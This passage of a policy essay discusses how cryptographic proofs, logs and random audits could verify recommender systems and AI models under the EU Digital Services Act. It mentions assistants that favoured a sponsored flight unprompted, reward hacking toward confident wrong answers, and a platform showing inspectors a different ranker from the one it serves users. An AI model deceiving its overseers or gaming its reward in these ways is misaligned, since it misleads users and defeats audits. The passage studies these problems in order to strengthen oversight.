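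Suppose sellers later buy fake reviews for a fifth of all products. The first assistant still gives good advice, while the second starts recommending bad products. A proof of training would be equally valid for either, because it shows only that the declared procedure produced the weights, not which of the two rules they implement. The developer may not know which rule it is.

The experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. Developers train such models to satisfy users, yet a mild hint about sponsorship led most of them to recommend the more expensive flight. The models recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthy (64.1% of the time) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%), although the system prompt did not ask for this. The experiments cannot show whether the cause was the reward, the training to follow system prompts, or patterns in the original training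 text.

The reward model can also be wrong about the training conversations themselves. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer confident ones, the reward model may score a confident wrong answer above a cautious right one. Training would then make the assistant more confident without making it more accurate. Liao and colleagues say their proofs do not cover such reward hacking, bias or unfairness.

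An auditor can test the committed assistant on fresh conversations, as in the audits of ranking models, but the result applies only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. If the auditor had collected the sample before sellers began buying fake reviews, both assistants would have received the same certificate.

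## How auditors and regulators could use the proofs

A platform that expects to fail random checks will not volunteer for them, so someone needs the power to require them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, already lets auditors and officials examine recommender systems. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. The Commission lists X as having 115.1 million users. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, with 159.1 million, as a search engine. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the strictest rules take effect four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI should have to assess ChatGPT's risks by about the end of December.

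### What the law already requires

The DSA does not ask for cryptographic proofs, and they would help with some of its articles more than others.

| Article | What it requires or allows | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language | Supplement the explanation with evidence that the live system uses those parameters |
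| 34–35 | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks to society | Little, because these duties mostly concern effects on people |
| 37 | An independent firm audits the largest platforms every year | Supplement the auditor's other evidence |
| 38 | The largest platforms offer a feed that does not rely on profiling | Come close to satisfying the duty |
| 40 | Regulators can demand data and explanations, and vetted researchers can request data | Supplement the data, but not replace an explanation |
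| 69 | Commission officials can inspect a company's premises, systems and algorithms | Supplement the inspection |
| 72 | The Commission can monitor compliance, order access to algorithms and appoint outside experts | Supply much of the evidence between inspections |

Article 27 of the *Digital Services Act* requires platforms to name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A list of weights does not fully meet this requirement, because the criterion with the largest weight may not contribute the most to the scores. In the two-post example, a copied link has the largest positive weight, but predicted replies account for 49% of all the points added or subtracted, and copied links for only 20%. A platform could prove such percentages for a whole day's feeds without revealing anyone's data, but it would still have to explain in words the reasons for the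 criteria's relative importance.

The law firm Freshfields also lists the duty to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A platform could prove that the program that ranked this feed received no data about the user. It would need to prove the same for the program that retrieved the items, because retrieval based on the user's history could personalize the feed before ranking began.

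The yearly audit under Article 37 ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The Commission's rules require reasonable assurance, not certainty, so a random sample of proofs would be suitable. The auditor would still have to judge things that no proof covers, such as whether ordinary users can understand the platform's explanation.

Article 40 requires platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms when a regulator asks. A proof can show that a program ran correctly, but not why engineers designed it that way. The same article lets platforms object to researchers' requests for data that would expose trade secrets. A zero-knowledge answer to the researcher's question could be a compromise. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), auditors are also expected to draw on the research that comes from these requests.

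### How investigators test recommenders today

The European Commission announced in November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the feed may harm people by repeatedly showing them videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok can still challenge these findings.

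The investigators were testing effects, so TikTok could not answer the Commission's main objection by proving that every feed followed its formula. Committed records could still help explain a result. For example, an auditor could replay a feed with and without an earlier tap on "not interested" to see whether the model had stopped using the tap or other signals had outweighed it.

Auditors could also use commitments to check who receives a safety feature. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal review found TikTok had withheld changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. A company could truthfully tell a regulator that it had introduced such a feature while one user in ten lacked it. If the company had committed to its experiment settings, an auditor who checked 29 users at random would have had a 95% chance of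 finding at least one in that group.

Platforms also influence what gets checked by choosing what to put in their risk reports. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. Users later used Grok to produce at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. One of the reports had rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

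### Where the EU's proceedings against X stand

The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it turned to X's recommender system and gave the company until 15 February to hand over detailed documentation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*). It also ordered X to preserve records of changes to its algorithms throughout 2025 (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*).

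In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches, which concerned its blue checkmarks, its advertising database and researchers' access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had accepted X's plan to comply.

In January 2026, the European Commission announced a new investigation into Grok and extended its 2023 case to cover X's duty to manage the risks of its recommender (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land, the extended case includes X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, shows no decision on either matter.

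The retention order relies on X to keep its records unaltered. If X had recorded a root for every version in a transparency log, the Commission could check that the files it received matched the versions X had used. The DSA also requires a platform to assess risks before it deploys a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. If X had logged a hash of its assessment too, the log would show whether the hash was entered before the new system's root, though not whether the assessment was adequate.

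### The case for inspection instead of proof

A regulator with legal access does not need zero-knowledge proofs. Commission officials can read the code, question engineers and demand the live model, and the law binds them to professional secrecy. They could rerun a disputed feed with far less computation than a proof would take. They may also find things that a proof would not reveal, such as an email about why the company chose a formula, or a second system that the company left out of the committed files. In the TikTok case, the Commission used less access than this. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

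But an inspection covers only the period inspectors examine, and X's weights keep changing. Franck and Peitz observe that ranking consists of continuous design choices rather than separate acts, which makes abuse hard to control afterward.

Inspectors also depend on what the company shows them. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, recall that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory test and change their performance during it. A platform could similarly show inspectors machines running a ranker that follows its declared objective, while using a different ranker for its users.

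Finally, an inspection convinces only people who trust the inspector. Vergnolle reports that the US administration has put intense pressure on the EU to scale back its enforcement of the DSA. If the Commission inspected X in private and announced that its feed departed from the published formula, X's supporters would have only the Commission's word for it. X's critics would be in the same position if the Commission cleared the company.

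These weaknesses are a strong argument for commitments and random checks, but a weaker one for zero knowledge. If X committed to every feed before a beacon selected some of them, Commission staff could replay the selected feeds under confidentiality and know that X had not prepared them for the inspection. Zero-knowledge proofs become necessary when the Commission or X wants to convince outsiders who cannot see the model or other people's data. Anyone must be able to check such a proof later, so an interactive proof such as ZKBoost's would not be enough, because it would convince only the verifier who took part.

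### TikTok's arrangement with Oracle

TikTok's US business already has a form of continuous inspection without cryptography. A US executive order of September 2025 approved its separation from ByteDance on the basis that American security partners would retrain and monitor the recommendation models that use Americans' data. When the new joint venture started in January 2026, it said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on US data inside Oracle's cloud. Oracle would help it continuously review and validate the source code, and outside experts would audit and certify its privacy and security programme.

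This goes further than an occasional visit, because Oracle hosts the system as well as reviewing its code. But the arrangement mainly governs who can access the data and who can change the software. Neither document sets a ranking formula that Oracle could check a feed against. Americans also have to trust Oracle's findings, and Oracle owns 15% of the joint venture and supplies its cloud. The DSA requires auditors to be independent of the platform, so it would not accept an auditor with those ties.

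Oracle could make its reviews more useful to outsiders with little extra computation. It could record the hash of each version it reviews in a public log, then sign a receipt for each feed identifying the version that produced it. Users would still have to trust Oracle, but it could not later change its account of which version it had approved.

### ZKMLOps

Researchers have started to work out how proofs would fit into companies' ordinary compliance work. In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) screened 1,427 papers on proof systems and named five properties that matter for checking AI: no exchange of messages, no trusted setup, little data needed for the proof, support for models in standard formats, and resistance to future quantum computers. They found that most research on proofs for machine learning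 covers running models, and much less covers training them or preparing data.

ZKMLOps, the framework that Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues built on this survey, adds proofs to MLOps, the routine by which companies build, release and monitor models. Their example is a bank that must show an auditing company that an approved model produced its credit risk scores:

1. The auditing company sends a request. The bank's software architect and machine-learning engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the stage it concerns and the proof system they have chosen.
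2. The software prepares the proof system and gives the auditor a verification key, a small file for checking proofs.
3. The bank runs the model on approved input data and generates a proof.
4. The auditor checks the proof, and the software returns "compliant" or "non compliant".

The bank discloses only the verification key and the proof, which protects its model. But the key belongs to one particular circuit. If the bank wrote that circuit and nobody else has read it, the auditor can't tell which statement has been proved, or whether the circuit leaves out half the model.

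The choice of proof system also needs an outside check. The example selects EZKL, which by default uses a trusted setup and cryptography that a large quantum computer could break, but describes it as quantum-secure and free of a trusted setup.

The researchers tested inference on small networks, using an 8-core machine and averaging ten runs:

| Model | Proof system | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
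|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | EZKL | 0.49 s | 10 ms | 24 KB |
| Simple network | SNARK | 0.75 s | 555 ms | 0.8 KB |
| Simple network | STARK | 315 s | 12 ms | 280 KB |
| Small image classifier | EZKL | 1.4 s | 14 ms | 96 KB |
| Small image classifier | SNARK | 0.80 s | 555 ms | 0.8 KB |
| Small image classifier | STARK | 2,608 s | 12 ms | 171 KB |
| LeNet-5, a larger classifier | EZKL | 65.7 s | 101 ms | 767 KB |
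| LeNet-5 | SNARK | 18.8 s | 611 ms | 0.8 KB |
| LeNet-5 | GKR | 0.33 s | 91 ms | 46 KB |

For LeNet-5, the specialized GKR prover was about 200 times as fast as EZKL. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may partly reflect how well programmers have optimized each tool. LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 parameters, and the Twitter-style ranker has about 800 times as many, so these times are of little use for estimating how long proofs for a feed would take. The framework's more useful contribution is the written record of what each audit is meant to prove, but its weakness is that the company being audited writes that record.

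### Who writes the statement

A platform that writes its own statement will be tempted to choose one that is easy to prove. It could take the model's predictions as given, prove only the weighted sum and the sorting, and put a "verified feed" badge on the app. The proof would take little computation and would nearly always be valid, but it would leave out retrieval, filtering and the model, where a hidden preference is more likely to be. X's risk reports show that a company can make a check easier by leaving something out.

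The regulator should therefore write the statement after consulting the platform, researchers and users, and publish it with a list of what it omits. For an ordinary feed it might read:

```
public       log entry for the version, declared formula,
             commitments to the user's data and the posts
private      model, user's history, complete candidate list
claim        the logged system retrieved, filtered and ranked
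             the posts in this feed by the declared rules
not covered  how X trained the model, whether moderators'
             labels are correct, how the feed affects the user
```

The platform could start with the ranking stage alone, provided it named the missing stages and accepted a deadline for adding them.

The wording of a rule matters even when a legislature writes it, because a platform can sometimes prove compliance without changing the order of posts. Martin reports that the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Suppose a child has told the app that they like astronomy, post A is about astronomy, and the platform adds 0.001 points to posts that match a stated interest. The platform could then prove that its formula doesn't rely solely on engagement. But post A's score rises only from 0.1166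 to 0.1176, still below post B's 0.1966. The bonus would have to exceed 0.08 to change the order.

A better statement would set a minimum effect, for example that stated interests change the top ten posts in at least a fifth of children's feeds. To prove the effect on a sampled feed, the platform would rank the same candidates with and without the bonus. It could use the same predictions both times, so the second ranking would add little computation.

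### Who reviews the code, draws the samples and keeps the log

Independent reviewers must confirm that the circuit, or the program inside the protected processor, checks the published statement. They should try to make it accept false claims, such as a feed with two posts swapped, a changed weight or a score large enough to wrap around. They should then build the program themselves and publish its hash. Two separate teams would be safer than one, because a single missing constraint can let a false proof pass.

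Under Article 37 the platform pays its auditor, who may hesitate to fail a client. The Commission could instead appoint the code reviewers as outside experts under Article 72 and pay them from the supervisory fee it already charges the largest platforms.

A public beacon should select the routine sample, and creators should be able to trigger some checks on their own posts. The auditor should add unannounced targeted checks, for instance during an election, and supply the fresh test data for certificates of a model's behaviour.

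The platform can run the log's servers as long as others witness the log. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator for the DSA, and these 27 regulators could be witnesses. If users' apps required signatures from 18 of them, at least nine would have to sign both of two conflicting versions of the log for apps to accept both. The log could also keep working with nine regulators offline. Universities and consumer groups should be witnesses too, for people who do not trust governments to watch a platform.

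### What follows a failed or missing proof

A failed check does not always mean fraud. Servers crash, and rounding differences can stop an honest platform from proving a close ranking. The response should depend on the evidence:

| What the auditor finds | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid, but the user's signed receipt shows another feed | The platform changed its record | Open a formal investigation |
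| The proof is invalid | Fraud, a software error or a rounding difference | Replay the feed from the stored inputs |
| The proof is missing | An outage or concealment | Allow three days, then replay the feed |
| The proof and the stored inputs are both missing | Data loss or concealment | Count it as a failure and check more feeds |

Auditors can also use the number of missing proofs to help detect tampering. Suppose an honest platform loses one proof in a thousand through ordinary faults. With 1,000 checks a day, it would lose about 30 proofs a month, and would lose more than 45 in fewer than 1% of months. If a platform also withheld proofs for another 0.1% of feeds because it had tampered with them, about 60 proofs would be missing in an average month, and more than 45 would be missing in roughly 97% of months.

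The auditor should publish every failure within days, without the user's data. Legal penalties would take longer. The DSA doesn't require proofs, so a missing one is not in itself a breach, but a proved departure from the published parameters could be evidence of a breach of Article 27. The Commission could create a firmer duty by accepting binding commitments from a platform, as it did from AliExpress in June 2025. Its list of enforcement actions also includes a monitoring trustee for those commitments. X could make similar commitments to maintain a log and answer random checks, and the Commission could fine it for breaking them.

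The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The company may examine the investigation file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

That procedure protects the company's right to defend itself, but it is slow. The Commission had not decided the recommender case against X almost three years after opening proceedings. Binding commitments should therefore also include an immediate remedy. For example, a platform that could not explain a cluster of failures within a week would have to return the affected users to the last version that had passed its checks until the auditor found the cause.
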